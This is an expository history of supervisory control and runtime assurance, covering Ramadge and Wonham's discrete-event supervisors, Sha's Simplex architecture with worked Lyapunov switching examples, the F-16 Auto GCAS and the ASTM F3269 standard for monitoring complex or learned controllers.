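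Engineers in refineries and chemical plants used "supervisory control" to mean a computer setting targets for other controllers. For example, a local controller might hold a distillation column at 150 °C by adjusting a steam valve. If the supervisory computer calculates that 152 °C would give a better yield from the current crude oil, it changes the target, and the local controller adjusts the valve to reach it.

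This resembles the lower part of Sheridan's arrangement, with a computer giving subgoals to a faster controller. But process engineers call the computer the "supervisor", a role Sheridan gives to the person. Neither the utilities' term nor the refineries' implies a safety monitor. If the computer calculates a dangerous target, the local controller will drive the process toward it unless a separate limit or trip prevents this.

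### Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors

In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham gave "supervisor" a mathematical meaning. They studied discrete-event systems, which change abruptly when an event occurs, such as a machine starting or a message arriving. Their paper *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* gives examples ranging from computer operating systems to complex industrial processes.

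The theory treats each event as a letter, each possible history of the plant as a word, and the set of all possible histories as a language. Some events are controllable, meaning the supervisor can prevent them, and the rest are uncontrollable. The supervisor follows events as they occur and disables some of the controllable ones, but it cannot force any event to happen.

A factory with two machines shows how this works. Machine 1 makes a part and puts it on a shelf that holds only one. Machine 2 takes the part from the shelf and finishes it. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting, but it cannot prevent a machine that has started from finishing. The rule is that machine 1 must never deliver a part to a full shelf, and machine 2 must never try to take one from an empty shelf.

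To enforce the second half of the rule, the supervisor disables the start of machine 2 while the shelf is empty. To enforce the first half, it has to disable the start of machine 1 whenever the shelf is full, because machine 1 delivers a part when it finishes, and finishing is an uncontrollable event that the supervisor cannot disable.

Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition identifies this problem in general. Let L be the set of all histories that the plant could produce, and K the set of histories that the designer wants to allow, including the beginning of every allowed history. K is controllable if, for every history s in K and every uncontrollable event u,

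if su is in L, then su is also in K

where su means the history s followed by the event u. In words, no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. If the factory's designer allows every history in which the shelf has not yet overflowed, the condition fails. One such history ends with a part on the shelf and machine 1 at work on another, and machine 1 may finish before machine 2 has cleared the shelf.

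Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) showed that whether a suitable supervisor exists can be decided by finding the largest controllable language within the one the designer allows. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* showed how to compute that language by repeating one operation until the result stops changing. For finite-state systems, the procedure ends after a finite number of steps.

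In the factory, each machine can be idle or working and the shelf can be empty or full, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. None of them breaks the rule by itself. The first pass removes the two states in which machine 1 is working and the shelf is full, since an uncontrollable event could cause an overflow from either. The second pass would remove any other state from which an uncontrollable event leads to one of those two, but there is none, so six states are left. The factory can enter the two removed states only if machine 1 starts while the shelf is full, and the supervisor can prevent that.

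The eight states correspond to the constraint set and the six to the safe set. When the shelf is full and machine 1 is at work, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the supervisor can no longer guarantee safety, as with the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. The procedure also finds the largest set of behaviour the supervisor can allow, so the supervisor interferes no more than the rule requires. Designers of safety filters have the same aim, and later researchers used related methods to build "shields" around learned controllers.

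Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor has little in common with Sheridan's human supervisor, who sets goals, understands the task and can take over the work. It can only forbid events, so it also differs from a runtime assurance mechanism with a backup controller. It could stop a driver from setting off towards the wall, but it could not apply the brakes if the car were already moving.

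## 1994–2001: the Simplex architecture

In the early 1990s Lui Sha, John Lehoczky, Marc Bodson and Ragunathan Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, mainly to let engineers replace control software in a running plant without having to trust the new version. An untrusted controller runs the plant for as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. Unlike a recovery block or Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, Simplex can respond after a bad command has taken effect, for example by braking a car that is already heading towards a wall.

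### The upgrade problem

Sha worked at the university's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense sponsors. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better way to run a process and shown on a pilot plant that it worked. The improvement required only new set-points and a small change to the order of the steps. But the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager did not want the improvement, and the factory never adopted it.

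Keeping the old software is not always an option either. In *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, a revision of their 1995 report, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996) point out that a system built from commercial parts has to cope with upgrades its vendors choose, and some of the new parts will contain bugs.

The usual protection against computer failure made upgrades harder. Engineers ran the same program on several computers and used the output that most of them agreed on. This protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. It also creates what Sha and his co-authors called the "upgrade paradox". Suppose a plant has three computers and the engineers install a better program on one of them. The two old programs outvote it whenever its output differs, so the plant gains nothing. If the engineers install it on two, the new program outvotes the old one, and a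 bug in it can bring down the plant.

### Analytic redundancy

The solution to the paradox was to stop requiring the controllers to agree. Two controllers are analytically redundant if both meet a given set of requirements, even when their outputs differ. Sha and colleagues give the example of an airliner's oxygen masks, which are analytically redundant to its pressurised air. Both keep the passengers alive, although passengers would not choose to wear masks for the whole flight. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, uses the example of power steering. The driver must be able to steer even when the power fails, so the car has a mechanical linkage that meets this requirement but not the requirement that steering be easy.

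The group had used the name "Simplex architecture" in a workshop paper by 1991, and Bodson and others described analytic redundancy in 1994. Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues gave an early statement of the method in *Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems* (1993), a progress report to the US Navy's research office. They were dissatisfied with recovery blocks and with N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote, because neither protects against a mistake in the specification. Under their method, the complex software stays in control while the plant is safe and the simple software determines that the complex software is behaving properly. They call a state unsafe if it is near one from which no action can recover the plant. Such states are close to the edge of what this reference calls the safe set.

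The method needs a different test from the one in a recovery block. A program can check whether a list is in order, but there is often no single correct command to compare a controller's output with. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the monitor only has to check whether the plant would still be recoverable after carrying out the command, not whether the command is correct. It rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other, even a clumsy one.

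Sha applied the same reasoning to people. After major surgery, a patient may control a pump that delivers morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify that the patient will use the button correctly, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses it.

### The parts and the changeover

The 1995 design groups the software for each part of a plant into a module. The module's application units do the ordinary control work, and engineers expect to replace them. Its safety unit contains the backup controller, and a management unit starts, stops and replaces the other units. The safety unit is optional because some plants are not harmed when their controller stops.

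The application units can communicate only with each other and with the safety unit, which handles everything that passes between them and the outside, so they cannot bypass it to reach the plant. Each module also has its own area of memory, so a faulty program in one module cannot overwrite another's data.

A faulty program can also do harm by using up the processor's time. If the primary controller enters an endless loop, the backup may never run. The management software can count the time each program uses, or the engineers can give the safety unit a higher priority, so that it interrupts the primary controller whenever the safety unit is due to run. The engineers can then use scheduling theory to check whether every task will finish on time. Two independent periodic tasks that do not block each other will always meet their deadlines if the more frequent one has priority and together they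 use no more than about 83 per cent of the processor's time. If the backup and monitor need 2 milliseconds in every 20 and the primary controller needs 12 in every 25, the total is 58 per cent, well below the limit.

To replace a controller while the plant is running, the software goes through four stages:

1. It creates the new unit beside the old one.
2. It gives the new unit the plant's measurements and any stored information it needs. The new unit calculates commands, which the software monitors but does not use.
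3. It waits for these commands to settle.
4. It turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's.

The third stage prevents a jolt at the changeover, much as SUPERMAN gradually removed the difference between its master and slave arms. A bug may show up only later, in conditions the trial did not include, so the monitor and backup remain in place.

In a version for three computers, one leads and the other two monitor it. They check whether the plant and the leader's commands stay within agreed bounds, rather than comparing those commands with their own. If they detect a violation, they remove the leader and one of them takes its place. Sha and colleagues state that this takes at most two of the longest sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable. If the longest period were 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 40 milliseconds. A better program can therefore improve control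 of the plant while running on only one computer, which resolves the upgrade paradox.

### When to switch

The central question is how far the monitor can let the plant go before the backup has to take over. Sha (2001) gave his answer in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a magazine article for software engineers. Foo's slide summary of the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lists three conditions: the backup must take over before the plant breaks a limit, it must be able to control the plant from that state, and the plant must then stay within its limits while returning to its target.

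The monitor therefore needs the boundary of a region, smaller than the constraint set, from which the backup can always recover. Engineers can find one with a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to every state of the plant. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls as long as the backup is in control. V is like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the marble can't climb, it stays in the part of the bowl below its starting height. So if every state with V ≤ 1 is within the plant's limits, the backup can take over in any of those states and keep the plant within its limits.

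Hobbs and colleagues give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. Take a cart of unit mass, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, pushed by a force u. Its motion follows

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u

where the prime means rate of change. The target is to be at rest at position 0, and neither x₁ nor x₂ may go beyond 1 in either direction. The backup applies the force

u = −x₁ − x₂

which acts like a spring pulling the cart back and a damper slowing it down. The Lyapunov function is

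V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

To check that V really falls, differentiate it and substitute x₂ for x₁′ and u for x₂′:

V′ = 2.4x₁x₂ + 0.2(x₂² + x₁u) + 2.2x₂u

Now put in the backup's force. The terms in x₁x₂ cancel, which leaves

V′ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂²

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so V falls whenever the backup is in control. The states with V = 1 form an ellipse that reaches 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits inside the limits. Within the ellipse the backup applies a force of at most 1.27, so a motor that can push with a force of 1.3 in either direction is strong enough.

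Three states show what the monitor would decide:

| Position and velocity | V | Inside the certified region? | What would happen under the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.625 | Yes | The cart turns back at 0.64 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.052 | No | The cart turns back at 0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 2.025 | No | The cart passes 1, and would do so even with a constant braking force of 1.3 |

None of these states breaks a limit at that moment, but the backup cannot recover from the third. It could recover from the second, even though that state is outside the certified region, since a slightly larger ellipse of the same shape would include it and still fit inside the limits. The ellipse with V = 1 covers about 69 per cent of the states that break no limit, so a monitor that uses it will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Sha's method reduces these interventions by using linear matrix inequalities,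 an optimisation technique, to find the largest ellipse that fits.

A computer checks the plant at intervals, so it has to switch a little before V reaches 1. Hobbs and colleagues therefore activate the backup in a narrow band just inside the boundary. For the cart, the primary controller's force is at most 1.3, so it can raise V by at most about 3.8 per second anywhere inside the ellipse. If the computer checks every hundredth of a second, V can rise by about 0.038 between checks, so switching to the backup once V reaches 0.96 is early enough. The arrangement with three computers can take two periods to remove a bad leader, so its backup would need to take over at 0.92.

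The designer also has to decide when to give control back. If the primary controller returns as soon as V drops below 0.96, it may push the cart straight out again, and the two controllers will alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out motors and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to wait until V has fallen much further, perhaps to 0.5.

This calculation requires a good model of the plant. Foo notes that chemical processes often lack a precise one, and that engineers may then have to find the recovery region by experiment. In *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, Ferreira and Krogh (1998) trained neural networks to estimate each controller's stability region and performance, then used the estimates to choose between controllers. They also gave sufficient conditions for the resulting system to be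 stable. A learned estimate may be less conservative than an ellipse, but it puts a hard-to-verify component in the switch, where an error can remove the protection.

### Trials on physical plants

The Carnegie Mellon group chose plants that fall over or run away when control fails. In one experiment, the controller tilted a beam to keep a ball in the right place. Lehoczky and colleagues found that the switching decision was very sensitive to measurement noise, particularly in the ball's velocity. In the cart example, near position 0.6 and velocity 0.6, an error of 0.05 in the measured velocity changes V by about 0.07, which exceeds the safety margin of 0.04 and so can change the switching decision.

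The researchers added an observer, an algorithm that estimates the plant's true state from noisy measurements, and could then run the experiment over a much larger range of states. They also split the simple controller into one part that recovered the plant from unsafe states and another that provided reliable everyday control until the complex controller could resume. The complex controller used fuzzy logic, which works with graded rules such as "if the ball is rather far to the left, tilt a lot". They noted that nobody had used fuzzy controllers for critical, unstable plants, because the controllers behaved unpredictably over a wide range of conditions.

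A second application went less well. The group wanted to use analytic redundancy in airborne radar tracking software, where developers hesitated to replace a simple, well-understood algorithm with better ones. Their partner, the MITRE Corporation, found that modifying the existing code for the experiment took far longer than expected, and planned to move to a simulator.

The best-known demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motor keeps moving its base. Sha and colleagues invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it was balancing the rod and to add any bugs they liked. The new software could improve the control but not worsen it. In the version with three computers, people could also use full administrator rights to attack one of them without degrading the control. The results are striking, but the 1995 report does not give the number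 of attempts, the kinds of bug or any measurements of the pendulum's motion. An audience is also unlikely to find the rare combinations of circumstances that cause trouble in a plant that runs for years.

Sha later moved to the University of Illinois, where his group put a pendulum online. According to Foo, visitors to this "Telelab" could submit their own control software and watch by video as it took over the pendulum. If the software performed badly, Telelab took back control before the rod fell.

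Other researchers tried the architecture on equipment closer to industry. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process for coating semiconductor wafers with thin films. Ferreira and Krogh used their neural networks to control the level of a submerged vessel in real time. By 2001, the idea had worked on several laboratory plants. The public demonstrations had shown that the backup could catch deliberate faults, but had not established how often it would fail in service.

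### Sha's argument for simplicity

In the 2001 article, Sha questioned the belief, held by many engineers, that diversity made software more reliable because different programs would contain different mistakes. He started from three premises: more complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are harder to find than the first, and every project has a limited budget. If a team writes three programs instead of one, it can spend only a third as much effort on each.

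Sha expressed this in a formula for the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Complexity here means the work needed to check the program, which has little to do with its running time. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

Suppose kt is 1, a full-featured program has a complexity of 1, and the team has 10 units of effort to divide equally between the programs it writes. If the programs fail independently and the acceptance test in a recovery block is perfect, the formula gives these results:

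| What the team builds | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One full program | 9.5% |
| Three full programs that vote | 16.7% |
| A recovery block with three full programs | 1.7% |
| A recovery block with one full program and one that is a fifth as complex | 0.7% |

Voting among three programs is less reliable than putting all the effort into one. The most reliable design has two programs, and it beats voting because the second program is simple. Sha concluded that the key to reliability is a simple, dependable core that can provide the essential functions, rather than the amount of diversity.

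The formula is an assumption chosen to fit the premises, not derived from records of real failures. It also supports Sha less clearly than the table suggests. If the single program is already more than about 96 per cent reliable, three programs that vote do better under the same formula. With 100 units of effort, for example, the single program fails 1 per cent of the time and the voting programs about 0.26 per cent. Most safety-critical software ought to be in this range. The case against voting in that range depends on doubts about whether separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiments had already raised.

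The case for a simple backup is stronger because it does not depend on the formula. Engineers can prove more about a small program than about a large one, and a backup that has already run for many years needs less new checking. Sha's favourite example was the Boeing 777 airliner, whose secondary flight controller uses older and simpler control laws. He still wanted the complex part built with care. In Foo's summary, the backup runs on a minimal operating system and fault-tolerant hardware, while the primary controller may use commercial software and methods as hard to verify as neural networks.

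### Shared sensors, wrong models and faulty switches

A simple backup cannot help if the monitor fails to detect that the plant is in danger. Suppose the cart is at position 0.8 and moving at 0.8, but a faulty sensor reports a velocity of 0.3. The monitor calculates V as 0.915 and leaves the primary controller in control. The true value of V is 1.6, and even the full force of 1.3 could no longer stop the cart before it reached 1. If the backup uses the same sensor, it will also brake too gently when it takes over, even if its software was written separately.

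Crenshaw (2008) reports in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, that a laboratory at Illinois had a problem of this kind with small cars that a computer located by camera. The cars sometimes collided. She redesigned the vision system along Simplex lines, so that it also gave a confidence estimate for each location, and cars stopped when their locations were too uncertain. In trials, the redesigned system located the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. That is a clear improvement, but a 1 per cent error rate would still mean 36 seconds of incorrect locations in every hour.

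The certified region also depends on the equations for the plant. From position 0.6 and velocity 0.6, where V is 0.9, the backup should turn the cart back at 0.77. If a damaged motor delivers only a quarter of the commanded force, the cart will run on to about 1.16 and break the limit. Neither controller's software has failed, but the ellipse was calculated for a cart with a working motor. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, acknowledge that physical failures can change the plant in this way and that the original design may then not work. They propose a more robust version for plants in which software and hardware may fail together.

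Finally, the switch can fail. In the two-program recovery block above, a test that missed one in ten of the full program's failures would raise the chance of failure from 0.7 to 2.5 per cent. A Simplex monitor that misses dangerous states similarly raises the chance of failure. Sha therefore wanted engineers to verify the architecture and the backup together. They have to show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt either one, that the backup always runs in time, and that the backup works correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible. The proof does not cover faults that nobody thought to include, such as the cart's misleading velocity sensor.

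## 1995–2021: runtime assurance in aircraft

While Sha's group was demonstrating Simplex on balancing rods, other computer scientists were using "run-time assurance" to mean checking a program against its specification as it ran. In the 2000s the US Air Force and its contractors used the term for flight systems that work much like Simplex. Auto GCAS, the best-known system that engineers now class as runtime assurance, monitors a pilot instead of a program. Its timing comes from a 1995 study of pilots.

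### A name from program checking

Insup Lee's group at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to catch errors that proofs and tests can miss. A proof that a design is correct does not rule out mistakes in the code that implements it, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues published their approach in *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance* (1998). *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications* (Lee, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) explained its three parts.

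The first part is a filter, made of small pieces of code that the system inserts into the program to report when chosen variables change. An event recogniser then translates these reports into events relevant to the specification. In a railway-crossing program, engineers might define "train in crossing" as a stored position below 800. Finally, a checker compares the sequence of events with the formal requirements, such as a rule that the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. Each event has a timestamp, so a rule can include a deadline. Before the program has stored any position, "train in crossing" is neither true nor false, so the logic gives it a third value, "undefined".

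The checker monitors the program, but the system has no backup controller to take over when the program breaks a rule. Lee and colleagues suggest that a violation may point to a dangerous condition that needs a human operator's attention, so intervention remains a person's job, as in Sheridan's scheme.

Lee's group was not the only one to use the phrase and may not have been the first. *Run-Time Assurance for Distributed Computing Systems* (2000) reports on a separate project that evaluated formal specifications while programs ran on several computers. The phrase still had the same meaning when Kim, Viswanathan and colleagues (2004), in *Java-MaC*, described the Pennsylvania group's tool as a "run-time assurance approach" for Java programs.

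### The Air Force programme

The Air Force began its own initiative that same year, according to John Schierman's talk *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*. Schierman led the work at Barron Associates, a small research company. Engineers had developed flight controllers that could adapt quickly to unforeseen changes in the aircraft, but lacked the tools to show that such controllers were safe enough to certify. Schierman's team started from Simplex and added a choice of several recovery actions.

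Accounts differ on who first applied the term "runtime assurance" to such systems. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) credits Barron Associates and the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin with the "original concept" and notes its similarity to Simplex. *ASTM F3269*, a paper on an aviation standard by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, credits Clark's study with applying the term to the Simplex framework. Clark's version is more plausible because it fits Schierman's date and because Clark had no reason to give others undue credit.

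Clark's account of the concept's origin does not mention Lee's earlier papers. "Assurance" was already a common word in aircraft certification, so the flight engineers could have come up with the phrase independently. The two groups had met by 2013, because Lee and his colleague Oleg Sokolsky wrote the chapter on monitoring and switching in Clark's study, but the flight engineers had adopted the name about a decade earlier.

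Clark repeated the familiar argument for concentrating the proof on a simple mechanism and applied it to Google's self-driving car, which had covered more than 100,000 miles in California with a driver on board to watch it and take over if it failed. Clark wrote that a certified bounding algorithm would have to replace this human monitor before the car could drive without one. He was proposing to automate the job that Sheridan gave the supervisor, although he did not mention Sheridan there.

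### Monitors at four levels

An unmanned aircraft has several controllers, each sending commands to the one below it. Schierman assumed that any of them might contain software too complex to certify, so he proposed a monitor at every level. Hobbs and colleagues describe what each monitor protects.

| Level | What the software decides | What the monitor protects |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | Which aircraft does which task | Safe allocation of tasks |
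| Flight management | The route, as a series of waypoints | Safe waypoints along the route |
| Guidance | How to turn and climb to follow the route | Safe guidance commands |
| Inner-loop control | How to move the control surfaces | The aircraft's stability |

Each level also has its own backup. If the mission planner sends an aircraft somewhere dangerous, a monitor on the control surfaces will not help, because the aircraft can fly there steadily.

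The levels depend on one another, so a switch at one level can invalidate a safety argument at another. Suppose an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second is about to make a turn with a radius of 300 metres. The radius of a level turn is

r = v²/(g tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At a bank of 45 degrees, the aircraft can turn within 255 metres, so the route is safe. If the inner-loop monitor now switches to a cautious backup that allows only 20 degrees, the tightest turn has a radius of 700 metres. The same route may now lead into a hillside, even though the software that planned it has not changed.

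Schierman's team addressed this with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each level guarantees and what it requires from the other levels to do so. For example, the guidance level guarantees to keep the aircraft near its planned path, provided that the inner loop is working within its limits and the route is valid. The monitors check these contracts during flight. In the turning example, the inner loop's cautious backup breaks an assumption the route depends on, so the levels above need to replan.

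The contracts are hard to combine because they use different kinds of mathematics. At the lowest level, a contract may limit the difference between commanded and measured motion. At the highest, it may concern the order of events. Schierman suggested temporal logic for these contracts, a formal language for rules such as "never enter the area before receiving permission". When he described the project, his team was still investigating how to analyse the different contracts together.

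### Auto GCAS reverses the roles

Collision with the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented, so an aircraft with no fault may fly into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS to prevent these collisions.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the pilot in this arrangement the "black box", a component whose workings engineers cannot inspect. The automatic system is the "white box" and contains no machine learning. This reverses Sheridan's scheme, in which the person watches the machine.

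*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes many such systems as acting as a "supervisor". But Auto GCAS performs only two of Sheridan's five supervisory functions, monitoring and intervening, and only for a single danger. It cannot plan a flight, teach the pilot or detect that the mission is a mistake.

### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS uses a digital map of terrain heights. During flight, the computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. If they intersect, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, meaning the wings produce a force of five times the aircraft's weight. It keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

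A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 600 miles per hour, or 880 feet per second. Gravity cancels about one g of the pull, so about four are left to bend the path upwards. The path is then roughly part of a circle with a radius of

r = v²/(4g) = 880²/(4 × 32) ≈ 6,050 feet

Levelling out from a 30-degree dive takes r(1 − cos 30°), or about 810 feet of height. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll its wings level, it loses another 440 feet. The recovery therefore has to start at least 1,250 feet above flat ground, plus any buffer. From a 45-degree dive, the same calculation gives about 2,400 feet.

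This differs from the cart in the previous section, whose engineers calculated an ellipse of safe states in advance. Such a boundary would be hard to draw for every combination of speed, attitude and terrain. Simulating one manoeuvre during flight is much simpler, and the computer needs only a new map when the aircraft flies somewhere else. But longer predicted paths are more sensitive to errors in the measurements or the model.

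The F-16 version evaluates only one manoeuvre, so its safe set leaves out states from which the aircraft could escape only by turning, such as when it faces a cliff too high to climb over. The designers accepted this smaller safe set in return for a recovery that they could verify beforehand and that pilots already knew from training. Adding manoeuvres can enlarge the safe set. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which keeps aircraft from hitting each other, evaluates nine, and experimental ground-avoidance systems for small drones and cargo aircraft evaluate three or more. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then use it.

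### The recovery of May 2016

The Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on the F-16 in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

The student's instructor was watching from another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe how he radioed an order to recover as the student passed 12,500 feet, then again at 11,000 and 9,000. A recorded voice in the cockpit also warned the student about his altitude and then told him to pull up, but he could not respond to the instructor or the recording. Auto GCAS started the recovery at about the time of the instructor's third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

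Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023). This count depends on judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but a pilot who was merely late might still have pulled up. The count also leaves out any crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent, so it does not show what share of such accidents the system stops. Even so, a single clear case like the one in 2016 is stronger evidence of practical value than any laboratory demonstration of Simplex.

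### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions, the system's purpose, third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and then "do not interfere". By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues' general definition of runtime assurance puts safety first and closeness to the primary controller's command second.

The "do no harm" requirement limits when a recovery may start. The system must not pull up while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, flying too slowly or at an extreme angle to the airflow. It must also stay inactive if equipment it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate hardware and software checks look for such failures.

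"Do not interfere" means that the system must not activate during a landing and that the terrain map must be accurate enough to avoid needless recoveries. The system must also notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. The requirements to detect a collision course, roll level and pull up come after these.

Giving collision prevention the lowest rank can save more aircraft. Suppose one version of the system prevents 99 per cent of crashes when switched on, but pilots switch it off on half their flights because it interrupts them so often. If the danger is the same on every flight, it prevents just under half of all crashes. A version that always stays on and prevents 90 per cent would save far more aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. One pilot's prediction is weak evidence of what others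 would do, but it explains why the designers worried about interrupting pilots.

Other machines, such as lifts, need the opposite balance. A lift designer can accept many false alarms to avoid one missed detection, because doors that reopen for no reason only annoy people, while doors that fail to detect a passenger can injure someone.

### The 1.5-second criterion

To avoid needless recoveries, the designers decided that a recovery was acceptable if it began after an alert pilot would have pulled up. The system would then never start a recovery for a pilot who was paying attention, however low he or she chose to fly.

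A 1995 study measured where that point lies. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing of the recovery, how aggressive it was and how anxious they had felt. The researchers expressed the timing as "time available", which is zero if a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground, and increases the earlier the recovery starts.

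From the results, they decided that a recovery is free of nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available. In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft loses 440 feet of height per second, or 660 feet in 1.5 seconds. The automatic recovery should therefore start between 1,250 and 1,910 feet above flat ground. If it starts higher, it may interrupt a pilot who has the dive under control, and if it starts lower, it will be too late.

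The limit comes from what pilots found comfortable, so another group of pilots, or the same group at night, might have produced a different one. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines nuisance without reference to pilots. Under its definition, a recovery is nuisance-free only if it uses the strongest permitted command and the aircraft's closest approach just reaches the edge of a forbidden zone above the ground. A computer can check both conditions exactly, but meeting them does not establish that pilots will find the timing acceptable.

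### Trust, the off switch and selectable protection

After Auto GCAS entered service, Lyons and colleagues published a study of fighter pilots' trust in it in 2016, and Ho and colleagues published one on pilots' trust in operational use in 2017. Hobbs and colleagues summarise both studies' findings without sample sizes, so their summary shows which features mattered to pilots but not how many pilots held each view.

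Lyons and colleagues found that pilots strongly liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was familiar and matched their training. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues do not define further. The order of the requirements was also critical to acceptance. Ho and colleagues found that trust depended on false alarms being very rare. In both studies, training and symbols on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's view, helped pilots understand what the system was doing.

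The off switch also increased trust, because a pilot who can stop a wrong recovery risks less by leaving the system on. The switch does little to reduce protection for an unconscious pilot, the case that worried the designers most, because that pilot cannot use it. But a disoriented pilot might wrongly believe the aircraft is climbing and interrupt a recovery that is saving it.

Pilots can also choose between two levels of protection. The "norm" setting has safety buffers large enough for most flying, but they would trigger repeated needless recoveries during deliberate low flying. The "min" setting shrinks the buffers to avoid this, but gives less protection.

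Because of these controls, Sheridan's roles are only partly reversed. The computer monitors the flying, but the pilot decides whether it does so and how cautiously, and can also start a recovery by hand. This comes close to what Billings wanted, which was for pilots to remain in command, because the computer can act without permission but not if the pilot keeps refusing.

### ASTM F3269

Auto GCAS was a single system for a military customer, but civil manufacturers needed a general way to persuade regulators. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes F3269 as the first set of certification recommendations for runtime assurance.

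The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function" and the backup controller the "recovery function". A component is "assured" if the manufacturer has produced enough evidence that it works to the required level. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, explain the requirements in the draft that went to a vote.

| Component | Job | Must it be assured? |
|---|---|---|
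| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft or one of its systems | No |
| Input manager | Checks data from unassured sources before other components use it | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a recovery function | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor has selected | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Yes |

The unassured part may be a neural network, a program whose source code is unavailable, or a component from the car industry that lacks the paperwork aviation requires. Manufacturers can improve the unassured part after certification with fewer changes to the approval. A manufacturer who has done some assurance work on it may claim partial credit.

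The standard also requires that, at every point where the complex function is to operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose an autopilot is meant to work from 40 to 200 knots, but its monitor works only up to 180 knots and its recovery function needs at least 60. The manufacturer must then either limit the autopilot to speeds between 60 and 180 knots or develop better components.

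ASTM published a second edition with a broader scope in 2021. The 2017 title refers to the "flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to the "behavior of aircraft systems". The revision group also wanted more advice on designing monitors, and requirements that state a result instead of prescribing a design. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the new edition allows for filters that adjust a command, as well as Simplex-type switches.

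Another addition allows several monitors, either voting or each checking for a different danger. They may recommend different recoveries, so the safety monitor as a whole must send the switch a single, unambiguous choice. The manufacturer must set clear priorities, but the standard does not specify how.

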